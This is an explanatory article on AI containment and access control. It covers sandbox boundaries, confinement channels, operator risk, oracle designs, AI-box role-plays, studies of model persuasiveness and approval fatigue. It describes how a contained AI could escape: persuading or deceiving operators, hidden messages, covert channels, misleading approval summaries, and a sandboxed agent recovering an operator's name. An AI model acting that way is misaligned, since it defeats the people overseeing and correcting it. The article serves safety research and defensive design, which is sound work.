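# Access control and containment of AI systems in sandboxed environments

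## What are a sandbox, its interface and its operators?

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Programmers used sandboxes for untrusted code long before they used them for AI. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that usually cannot access the files or network of the computer that runs it. AI developers and government testers now run AI models under similar limits, because a model that can write and execute code may use that ability in ways its developers did not foresee. Their goal is containment, which means preventing an AI system from affecting anything outside its environment without authorization, while still being able to observe its behaviour reliably.

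People have to set a sandboxed model's tasks, read its output, change its environment and switch it off. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may do each of these things. It includes physical measures, such as a badge reader on a server-room door, as well as passwords, because several definitions in NIST's *access control* entry cover both admission to buildings and the use of information.

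### A test on a mock company

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a new model, whether it could break into a company's computers. Testers build a fake company for it to attack, using a few virtual machines (software imitations of whole computers) that act as office laptops, a mail server and a database, all filled with invented staff and records. The model gets a command line on one of the laptops and an instruction to fetch a particular record from the database. Security specialists call a mock network like this a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, designs its own cyber ranges. It often has to work quickly, and a speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* described having only a short time with a model before its release.

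In UK AISI's tests, the model runs outside the fake company, and its actions take effect inside it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect, the institute's open-source testing program, does this. Inspect also runs outside the sandbox and sends the model its task. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, meaning an action that Inspect carries out for it, such as running a command on the laptop. Inspect runs the command inside the sandbox and returns the output, and the model makes its next request. A model working in a loop like this is called an agent. The separation helps security because every action in the sandbox begins as a command that Inspect issued from outside. It doesn't guarantee security, and UK AISI raises the possibility that a future agent could attack Inspect itself.

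The example has six parts: the model, the environment (the fake company), the tools, the network boundary that controls which connections may leave the fake company, the logs, and the people. An interface is any point where people or other programs send input to the contained system, read its output or change its environment. This small test has seven interfaces. An operator is a person, or an AI agent acting for a person, with rights to use an interface.

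| Interface | What passes through it | Who needs rights to it |
|---|---|---|
| Test program and model | The task, the model's replies, its requests for tools | Researchers who write the task |
| Test program and fake company | Commands going in, printed results coming back | The test program alone |
| Fake company and outside world | Nothing, or a short list of permitted connections | The engineer who sets the network rules |
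| Researchers and test program | Starting, stopping, choice of task and tools | Researchers running this test |
| Engineers and fake company | Building, repairing and wiping the machines | Engineers, between runs |
| Developer's staff and model | Which version runs, and whether its refusals are on | A few named staff |
| Reviewers and logs | Records, for reading only | Reviewers who do not run the tests |

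### Two boundaries

Some of these interfaces limit what the model can reach. UK AISI sorts these limits by whether they apply to the tools the model may use, the host machine it must not break into, or the network beyond. Together, these limits form the reach boundary. The access boundary limits who can reach the model, its settings and its surroundings. The institute's own infrastructure partly reflects this division. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists a layer called Isolate, which matches containment to the risk of the work, and a layer called Connect, which sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. Connect is narrower than a full access boundary because its stated purposes are auditing and cost control.

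Either boundary can fail while the other holds. If the engineer mistypes a network rule and connects the fake company to the internet, the model may follow its instructions and start probing machines that belong to somebody else, even though everyone with a login is a vetted employee doing the job as assigned. If the network rules block every outside connection but a thief has a researcher's password, the thief can log in, ask the model how to attack a real firm, and copy the answer off the screen. The model's output can then do harm outside the sandbox even though the sandbox worked as its builders intended.

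UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an experiment in which a sandbox's reach boundary leaked even though its access boundary was intact and no unauthorized person had touched anything. Researchers put an open-source coding agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform. They blocked outside network access, apart from internal relays to the language models it needed, and told it to find out all it could about how and why it was there. The agent named the institute, worked out the full name of an employee who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of research projects. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information. Because the agent was told to look, the experiment is not evidence that an agent would do so unprompted. An operator's name would also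 help someone attack the access boundary.

### Lampson's confined program

The reach boundary has a specific precedent in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer on a shared computer who runs someone else's program on private data. Computer scientists already knew how to stop such a program from opening files that the customer had not granted it, but the program could still secretly send its owner the data it legitimately needed. Unlike wrong answers, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

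He sorted leaks into three types of channel. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill, with extra information encoded in them. Covert channels were never meant to carry information; his example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Rough equivalents in the mock company would be a file that survives on an unwiped machine, the model's written report, and the timing of its commands.

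Forbidding the program to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson considered this impractical and looked for a weaker rule. Under his rule of transitivity, a confined program may call another program, but that program must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. So if the fake company can contact a software repository, somebody has to trust the repository or put it inside the boundary. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channels and the core of the operating system enforces it. He conceded that enforcement might require a lot of resources, and that a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could cap its rate instead.

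All his remedies act on the program or the computer. Yet each leak in his list also needs a receiver, usually the program's owner, with enough access to the same machine to collect what the program left there. A second way to close a channel is therefore to restrict receivers, which is the purpose of the access boundary. This applies imperfectly to AI, because a model's receiver need not be an accomplice. It can be a researcher who reads the model's report and acts on it in good faith.

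### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles that apply to both people and programs. They offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules, because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They also noted that protecting a shared machine is hard because the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

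Much of the vocabulary of access control appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems." Authentication means verifying a person's claimed identity, and authorization means granting them access to something. A researcher who logs in to the mock-company test has been authenticated but may not be authorized to edit the network rules. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly for limiting the damage from accidents and errors, but it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check after a misuse.

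Under their principle of separation of privilege, a lock should have two keys wherever feasible, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. They give bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. The two-person rule applies this principle to people by requiring two authorized people to approve an action, such as switching off the model's refusals, before it happens. NIST's *two-person control* entry, which concerns the guarding of material, also requires each person to be able to spot an incorrect procedure. A second signature from someone who can't read a network rule therefore adds little protection.

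Separation of duties divides a job among people instead of making them decide jointly. NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* recommends that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, which the people and systems recorded cannot alter. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed an early version called compromise recording. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can get into only by leaving damage that the owner will notice. They wrote that computer systems of the time rarely relied on the idea, because a clever attacker could undo the damage and erase the record of it. The ban on altering an audit log is important because it guards against this.

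Of the remaining principles, fail-safe defaults is the most relevant to the mistyped network rule. It means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions then tends to block something useful, which users soon report, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access, including during maintenance and recovery. Psychological acceptability means that the controls must be easy enough for people to routinely apply them correctly. The other three principles are to keep the mechanism small, to avoid relying on the secrecy of its design, and to share as little of it as possible between users.

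Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that a list of who has access is never enough to show who could gain it. To learn whether a user called O'Hara could get at a file, one must ask whether O'Hara may change the file's access list, whether O'Hara may change the list of people who may change it, and so on. In the mock company, a researcher who cannot edit the network rules but can add names to the engineers' group can, in effect, edit the rules. The two boundaries depend on each other because whoever controls the sandbox's settings controls what the model can reach.

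### Six requirements for a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) brought this tradition to AI. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task. The paper lists six requirements for a container in which researchers could test such a system before they understand it.

1. Prevent unintended channels. Developers should know everything that the system interacts with. Blocking the internet is the obvious part, but stray radio signals, deleted files still on a disk and anything that persists between tests also count.
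2. Keep logs intact. The system has no direct control over its log files, and a programmer who inspects it sees the computation that really took place.
3. Allow reliable checks. Tripwires shut the system down if it strays outside its permitted area, and it can neither remove them nor examine them in detail.
4. Make runs reproducible. The same inputs give the same result, with all randomness coming from a known starting value, so that testers can replay odd behaviour and study it.
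5. Support secure reset. After a test the hardware returns to a pristine state, which means the system must never get to rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into devices.
6. Isolate tests from each other. Experiments that share hardware or run at the same time cannot exchange information.

Reproducibility and secure reset depend mostly on software and hardware, although an engineer can make a run unrepeatable by repairing a machine partway through, or leave traces for the next model by skipping the wipe. Isolation between tests is also largely technical, but it depends on how much access people grant. The OpenClaw agent obtained a list of more than a thousand model names from across UK AISI's work, and credentials limited to its own test would presumably have given it far less.

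The other three requirements depend heavily on people. Babcock and colleagues protect the logs from the AI, but an operator who can edit them can ruin them just as thoroughly. A tripwire stops the run and notifies the developers, but somebody must then have the authority to keep it stopped, and somebody always has the right to turn the tripwire off. Preventing unintended channels depends on people most of all. Even when a computer is disconnected from every network, Babcock and colleagues expect that developers may create their own connections to get round technical problems. Operators are channels too, since a clever system might persuade one of them to release it. The container provides the means to control communication, but the developers must decide who may communicate with the system and how. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues knew of no available software that met all six requirements.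 They also graded containment as light, medium or heavy by the burden it places on developers.

### Sandboxes in tests and in products

A coding assistant on a customer's laptop may also run in a sandbox, but for a different purpose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in an engineering post how it uses sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing connections to limit what its agents can do. Its three main agent products serve different audiences and have different containment designs. NVIDIA, the chip maker, recommends stopping such agents from reading files outside the folder they are working in and from writing to configuration files. These rules protect the customer's own files and machine, whereas the mock company's sandbox contains nothing of value and is there to protect everything outside it.

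The access boundary differs even more. A product's operators are its customers, so the vendor cannot restrict the interface to a few known employees, and Anthropic counts misuse by users among the risks it must design for. The vendor has to rely more on the reach boundary and on the model's refusals. Testers may turn those refusals off to measure the most a model can do, and UK AISI increasingly runs tests in which the agent's task is to escape its sandbox. Without refusals, containment depends far more on who the operators are and how they have configured the sandbox.

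Operators decide how a sandbox is configured. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers two levels of isolation on its testing platform. Under "strict", the sandbox runs without special privileges and can reach only what the test's configuration allows. Under "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, which is lighter than a virtual machine, and network access is set separately for each task. METR advises using strict for every test that can run that way. A test that specifies neither level runs under standard, unless the person who set up the platform chose otherwise.

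## How does limiting who operates the interface help contain an AI?

A sandbox with no technical flaws still fails if an operator opens it. In the mock-company test, an engineer might connect the fake company to the internet because the model talked them into it, because they misread a setting, or because they wanted the model to get out. Someone who stole the engineer's password might do the same. An operator can also do harm without opening the sandbox, by running a program that the model wrote. A laboratory can respond by having fewer operators, limiting their access rights, screening and training them, or requiring a second person to approve risky actions. How much each measure helps depends on the kind of failure.

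### Five ways people undo a container

The containment failure most specific to AI is the system persuading an operator to release it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) thought that an AI with human-level social skills could have many ways to manipulate people into doing this, and that a more capable one could also bargain or make threats. Their evidence that operators might give in came from informal role-play experiments. With fewer operators, the AI has fewer people to try to persuade and is less likely to find one who is unusually suggestible.

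Restricting what operators can do probably helps more than screening or training them. The forum post *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy* proposes that only people who are unable to release the system should interact with it. A researcher persuaded by the model would then have to convince an engineer who had never spoken to it. Requiring a second person to approve any release adds the same obstacle. The post also suggests screening out people with risk factors for manipulation and training the rest to recognize persuasion, but both depend on someone anticipating the kind of manipulation the system uses.

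Screening operators for loyalty doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Babcock and colleagues point out that the high stakes of working with an AGI could put people under stress, which makes mistakes more likely. Having fewer operators may also lead to more errors if the same work leaves each of them more tired. Training helps, as does having a second person check network rules before they take effect. Narrower permissions limit the damage, because a researcher who can't edit the network rules can't break them by accident.

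Babcock and colleagues warn that developers might mistakenly ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to be raising false alarms. A laboratory can make this less likely by reserving the right to disable tripwires for someone whose work the alarms don't interrupt.

An employee might also release the system on purpose, and the guidelines mention ideology as a motive. Training won't help, since the employee already knows what they are doing. Screening targets the problem directly, but it only tests someone's views on the day of the check, and those views could change after a year of conversations with the system. Having fewer operators lowers the chance that one of them will want to release it for ideological reasons. Requiring a second approver probably helps most, because the employee would then need an accomplice or a convincing lie.

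According to the guidelines, a laboratory with a working AGI prototype is likely to attract spies. A spy can bribe or impersonate an operator, so having fewer operators leaves fewer targets, although each remaining one becomes more valuable. Narrower access rights limit what a thief can do with a stolen password, and training can teach operators to spot a fake login page. Screening employees may catch a planted spy but won't detect a stolen password. Requiring a second person's approval stops a thief who has one password, unless the stolen account can create other accounts. None of these measures stops an attacker who breaks into the server through a software flaw.

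In the last kind of failure, the sandbox stays secure but someone takes a harmful output outside it. For example, a researcher might copy a script from the model's report onto an office computer. Babcock and colleagues note that the actions that release an AI can look harmless or unrelated, especially to people who don't understand the technical significance of an act like plugging in a cable. Reducing the number of operators does little if the report circulates among people who never had a login. In slides on containment, Babcock asks which outputs are safe to look at and who should see them, and he considers publishing them much riskier than showing them to developers. It is therefore more useful to limit who reads the output and where anyone may run code that the model wrote. Screening people adds little, but training can teach them to treat every output as untrusted.

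A second reviewer can catch a harmful script if they understand it. However, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof concerns arbitrary programs, so reviewers can avoid the problem by rejecting any script they don't fully understand, though this means rejecting some useful ones.

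### How much does a smaller team help?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of operators seems so important. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance per year of opening the boundary, and that one operator's failure doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely. Each operator then has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a failure. The chance that all n operators do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one failure is:

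1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

This comes to about 10% with 10 operators and about 87% with 200. The same reasoning applies to the number of systems. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes keeping many superintelligent systems in separate boxes, but concedes that this raises the risk of at least one escape.

The formula overstates the risk for a large team whose members share the same weaknesses. If all 200 operators would fail in the same circumstances, the yearly risk would be 1%, the same as for one operator. The risk for a real team is presumably somewhere between 1% and the formula's result.

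A more serious problem is that the formula assigns the same risk to someone who logs in twice a year as to someone who works with the system all day. Persuasion and mistakes can only happen during contact with the system, so it makes more sense to base the risk on hours of contact. Suppose the 1% is the risk from 100 hours. If the team spends a combined H hours with the system in a year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99^(H/100), and the number of people no longer appears in the formula.

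| Team (invented figures) | Total contact hours that carry risk | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 100 hours each | 20,000 | 87% |
| 10 people, 2,000 hours each | 20,000 | 87% |
| 10 people, 100 hours each | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 people, 2,000 hours each, with the right to open the boundary for a tenth of that time | 2,000 | 18% |
| 10 people, 2,000 hours each, half as likely to fail in any hour | 20,000, at half the rate | 63% |

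Cutting the team from 200 to 10 does not reduce the risk if the 10 take over all the work. Each person then works 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year, and has an 18% chance of failing during that time. The first calculation showed a drop from 87% to 10% because it also cut contact hours by 95%. To reduce the risk, the laboratory has to cut the hours, narrow operators' rights, or find more careful people. Doing the last two together, as in the bottom two rows of the table, brings the risk down to about 10%.

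Some risks depend on how many people have access, because a thief can steal a password while its owner is asleep, and an employee who wants to free the system needs only a moment. Suppose each person on the access list adds a 0.5% yearly risk of such an incident, however little they work. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then about 63% with 200 people and 5% with 10. A laboratory that worries mainly about spies and ideological insiders therefore has good reason to shorten its access list, even if total hours stay the same, while one that worries mainly about persuasion and mistakes should consider total hours first.

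Turchin (2021) does a similar calculation in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, but counts uses of the system instead of hours. If each use of a question-answering AGI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is about 90%. He concludes that people should use such a system as rarely as possible. For instance, they could ask it once to write a narrower program that searches for life-extending drugs, instead of asking it about each drug.

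This assumes that every use carries the same risk, which Turchin's own example makes doubtful. A whole program gives the system far more room to hide something than an answer about one drug does, so one large request may be more dangerous than many small ones. Rationing also fails if the risk per use is high enough, and Turchin thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would be unsafe to run even once.

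### What a second approver adds

Under a two-person rule, a harmful request gets through only if both approvers wrongly approve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approver alone would wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 1% of them (10% of 10%).

The improvement shrinks if something misleads both approvers at once. Suppose 4% of harmful requests come with a summary so misleading that anyone who relies on it will approve. The model might have written the summary and described a new network rule as routine maintenance. On the other 96% of requests, each approver errs independently 6.25% of the time, so each still approves 10% of harmful requests overall. The chance that both approve is now:

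0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.044

The second approver cuts the failure rate from 10% to 4.4%, a useful reduction but still well above 1%. A third would lower it only to about 4.0%, and adding more could not bring it below 4%, because all the approvers would be reading the same summary.

Giving the second approver separate evidence therefore helps more than requiring more signatures. The second approver could read the network rule itself instead of relying on anyone's description of it, including their colleague's. It also helps if they have had no contact with the system. Shared weaknesses made a large team less likely to produce at least one failure in the earlier calculation, but they make the team more dangerous here because the two-person rule only works if the approvers don't both fail at once.

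### Are a few carefully chosen people safer?

Babcock and colleagues note that most research on human error in security is about laypeople, or about staff spread across a large company. Containment should be easier in this respect because only a very small number of people need to interact directly with an AGI, so the laboratory can screen and train them carefully. A budget that pays for one day of training for each of 200 people would pay for 20 days for each of 10. The laboratory could also afford thorough background checks and regular drills for a small group.

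The guidelines also give a counterargument, that those few people could be exposed to extremely clever trickery. This could cancel the benefit of limiting access. The calculation above assumed that an operator's hundredth hour with the system is as risky as the first, but over 2,000 hours a system could learn what flatters or worries a particular person. If this doubled the risk of each hour, the small team's yearly risk would rise from 87% to 98%. If screening and training instead halved the hourly risk, the yearly risk would fall to 63%.

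The disagreement is over whether careful selection of operators lowers the risk per hour by more than concentrated exposure raises it. In 2017 nobody had the evidence to settle this. Babcock and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet explored how to counter the persuasion seen in the role-play experiments, or how a system might get people to open a container by accident.

The forum post recommends working in shifts, so that no member of a small team spends too long with the system. Shifts leave the total hours of exposure unchanged, so they help only if the effects build up within one person. They also require more people, which reduces the benefit of keeping the team small.

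Another option is to limit what the system knows about its operators. The guidelines suggest preventing an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and they list personal details about the researchers, along with books on psychology and negotiation, as material that could help it escape. This is hard to do thoroughly, given that the OpenClaw agent worked out an operator's full name from inside its sandbox. Limiting such information also conflicts with the work of safety researchers who hope to train AI systems to learn what people value, because this training requires information about human preferences that would also be useful for manipulating people.

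Even if only a small team operates the interface, the system may be able to reach other people. Babcock and colleagues raise the possibility that an AGI could get hidden messages to untrained staff or distant third parties. They recommend identifying which ordinary actions near the system carry unexpected risks and warning the people who work there. For example, a technician who maintains the building's power supply would need some of the same training as the operators, even if they never use the interface.

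### Restricting what operators can be told

Limiting who operates the interface does not limit what the AI may tell those operators. Lampson suggested capping the rate of information leaks that could not be fully closed, and several writers have proposed a similar limit on an AI's answers. An operator who receives very little information from the AI is harder to persuade, no matter how long they spend at the screen.

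In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined the confinement problem for AI and proposed a protocol for communicating with a confined superintelligence. He described security levels from unrestricted conversation to no communication at all, and favoured an intermediate level based on "safe questions", which a human could answer without the system's help.

His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work, so he asks the system which to try first. If the system picks the right one, the cure arrives three years earlier. If it picks the wrong one, the scientist still finds the cure in the end. The answer is a single bit, a choice between two options, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A group of experts could check beforehand that a question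 is safe.

Restricting the system to yes-or-no answers gives much less protection as the number of questions grows. Each answer doubles the number of messages the system could send, so 10 answers allow 1,024 messages and 20 allow more than a million. That is still far fewer than a page of text allows, but a laboratory would have to limit questions as carefully as contact hours. Safe questions may also be rare, because the scientist has to know in advance that both options are harmless and about equally promising, which means somebody must already have done most of the work.

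Yampolskiy also wanted only unintelligent programs, which could not release the AI, to supervise and interact with it. This restricts operators' rights about as far as possible, since a program can't develop sympathy for the AI. But a program can have bugs, and a person still has to read the AI's answer at some point and decide what to do about it.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a broader category called Oracle AI, which covers systems that act on the world only by answering questions. They considered several ways to check the honesty of these systems. Operators could mix in questions whose answers they already know, or put the same question to several differently built systems and compare the results. These checks could expose a false answer, but they would be less useful against a true answer that the system chose because of how its readers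 would react.

Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, concludes that oracles are safer than AIs that can act freely but still not particularly safe, because people remain vulnerable to social engineering or may simply come to depend on the system. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) starts from the assumption that the box itself is perfect and the answers are the only way out. It proposes two designs:

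- A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a limited set of answers, all of which people know or strongly suspect to be safe.
- A counterfactual oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so it has no motive to manipulate the reader.

The low-bandwidth design makes containment depend partly on whoever writes the list of permitted answers. That person can widen the channel without changing the sandbox, so the right to edit the list needs at least as much protection as the right to edit the network rules. The counterfactual design depends less on the operators and more on the system's goals. If the system cares about what happens after it shuts down, it again has a motive to manipulate people.

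*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proposes sealing the operator in as well. The operator works in a glass box inside a concrete chamber, with a near-vacuum between the layers. The computer sits in the chamber's inner wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware until the session ends. The paper estimates that a nation or a large company could easily afford this setup. An operator persuaded by the system can do nothing for it during the session, but will remember everything they read when they leave. The design therefore also depends on the system seeking reward only within the current session.

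All these restrictions make the system less useful. Babcock and colleagues class allowing only a small number of yes-or-no questions as heavy containment, and doubt that researchers would accept such a handicap, particularly when competitors don't. This limit would make the mock-company test impossible, because a model has to send a long series of commands to attack a network. A milder version restricts only the most sensitive output. For example, the guidelines suggest that a tripwire might have to censor the details of what set it off, so that the alarm doesn't deliver the system's message to the responder. The responder then knows less about what went wrong.

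In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy says that secure long-term confinement of a superintelligence is unlikely, but he hopes that his protocol of restricted answers will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He is more pessimistic in *On Controllability of AI*, where he describes powerful systems as uncontainable. Even the extra time depends on people keeping to the restrictions. If a few one-bit answers turn out to be valuable, someone in the laboratory will want to ask for two bits, and later for a short explanation, even if the system makes no attempt to persuade them.

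## Can operators be persuaded, deceived or worn down?

The evidence on how operators fail comes from role-plays in which one person plays the AI, experiments on how well chatbots change people's minds, and usage data on a coding assistant. None of it measures how often a trained operator would release a dangerous system, so it can't replace the invented failure rates in the operator-risk calculation. It is more useful for working out which controls help against which kind of failure.

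### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its programmers. They said they could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with a sceptic as the gatekeeper, who had the power to release it. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason or none. The gatekeeper would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for holding out, but both gatekeepers let him out.

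He later played three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. In total, he persuaded three of his five gatekeepers. Both who refused had thousands of dollars at stake, so the earlier gatekeepers may have been less careful because they had little to lose, although he also persuaded one person at the higher stakes.

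Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. A reference page on LessWrong, the forum where many of the players met, describes 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. Many, but not all, of them released him. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins from 2013, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. He had lost a game as the AI that January, and he lost two more games in September. He thought the AI player usually lost. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes the AI player's loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

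In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes starting the game certain of winning, then letting the AI out after about four hours. No money was at stake. The two players lived together, so the AI player knew the gatekeeper well. Datawitch points out that a real operator might face a far more capable opponent for eight hours every day.

These games are hard to learn from because the players kept their transcripts secret. Yudkowsky made secrecy a rule so that nobody could read what had worked on one gatekeeper and decide that it would never have worked on them. But without a transcript, nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded by an argument, did a friend a favour or wanted to publicize the dangers of AI. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted third party could read the logs and answer only questions like these. In Tuxedage's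 winning game, another forum member read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

The gatekeepers also chose to take part. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who argued for boxing AI and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage was curious about which arguments might work. These volunteers are not much like employees whom a laboratory has screened and trained. Gatekeepers who win easily may also not report it, as one such winner suggested. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

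The rules also remove most of the protection an access boundary provides. A single gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and can't consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* said that with a real AI they would think overnight and ask other people. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but wasn't authorized to, and said he didn't have time to run them. A laboratory could learn more from those versions.

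In other respects the rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it, so tricks don't count. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous design that a real AI could use to escape doesn't count either. The games therefore test persuasion but not deception.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* objects that prison guards rarely choose to free prisoners, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and doubts that the role-plays apply to real guards. This is a reasonable objection, but prison conditions may explain the rarity as much as the guards' own resistance does, since a guard who wanted to free someone would have to get past colleagues and locked doors and could expect punishment. The role-plays do suggest that some people who feel sure they would refuse are wrong, even when their opponent is an ordinary person.

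### How persuasive are current models?

The evidence on how persuasive AI models are is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner, either a person or an AI model, who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

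Every group of human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues that everyone argued about.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
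| 87 of the best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI models | Written instructions | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for the AI.

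The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. A laboratory could impose a similar limit on a contained model's messages. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so short messages alone don't make a model safe to talk to.

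The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for about seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

### Would a trained operator hold out?

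An operator should be harder to persuade than these participants. The participants had no rule to follow and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The donation cost them at most £1 and went to a respected charity, whereas an operator who opened a sandbox would be breaking a rule and risking their job. The average shift of 13 points also doesn't show how many people would do that.

People who start out opposed can still be persuaded. Among participants who initially disagreed with the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. Operators would know that they were talking to a machine, but this may not protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

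In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes another experiment, which gave people a reason to resist persuasion. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for correct answers, while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which might be wrong. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, who could also earn a bonus for succeeding. However, a quiz bonus is a weak incentive compared with the risk of losing a career or causing a catastrophe.

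The biggest difference is probably that an operator with a firm rule can lose the argument and still refuse. The role-play gatekeepers could also do this, but some gave in anyway.

The AI's persuasive effect faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This suggests that a waiting period would help operators, though it doesn't show whether a night or a week would be enough. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage later said that, after some thought, they no longer stood by the decision. But an operator talks to the system repeatedly, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

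### Approval fatigue

An operator can also approve something harmful without being persuaded to. Claude Code, a coding assistant, originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic found that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, and that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

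The 93% figure is the share of all requests that users approve, not the share they get wrong. Most of what a coding assistant asks to do is presumably harmless, and a perfectly careful user would approve it. Containment depends on the share of harmful requests that users approve, which could be almost any number even when the overall rate is 93%. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a user who approves 930 and refuses 70 might have stopped all five or none of them.

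Anthropic's first response was to have the assistant ask for permission less often. It added a sandbox in which the assistant could read files and write inside its working folder, with network access off by default. This reduced the number of requests by 84%. Most of the remaining requests would presumably concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, which are the most important to read. However, the figure doesn't measure mistakes, so users may not have judged the remaining requests any better.

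Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the assistant more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic warns that this only works if the user notices those signs, which becomes harder as commands get more complicated or several agents run at once. Watching for trouble also works much better for mistakes that people can undo, such as a bad file edit, than for ones they can't, such as sending data off the computer.

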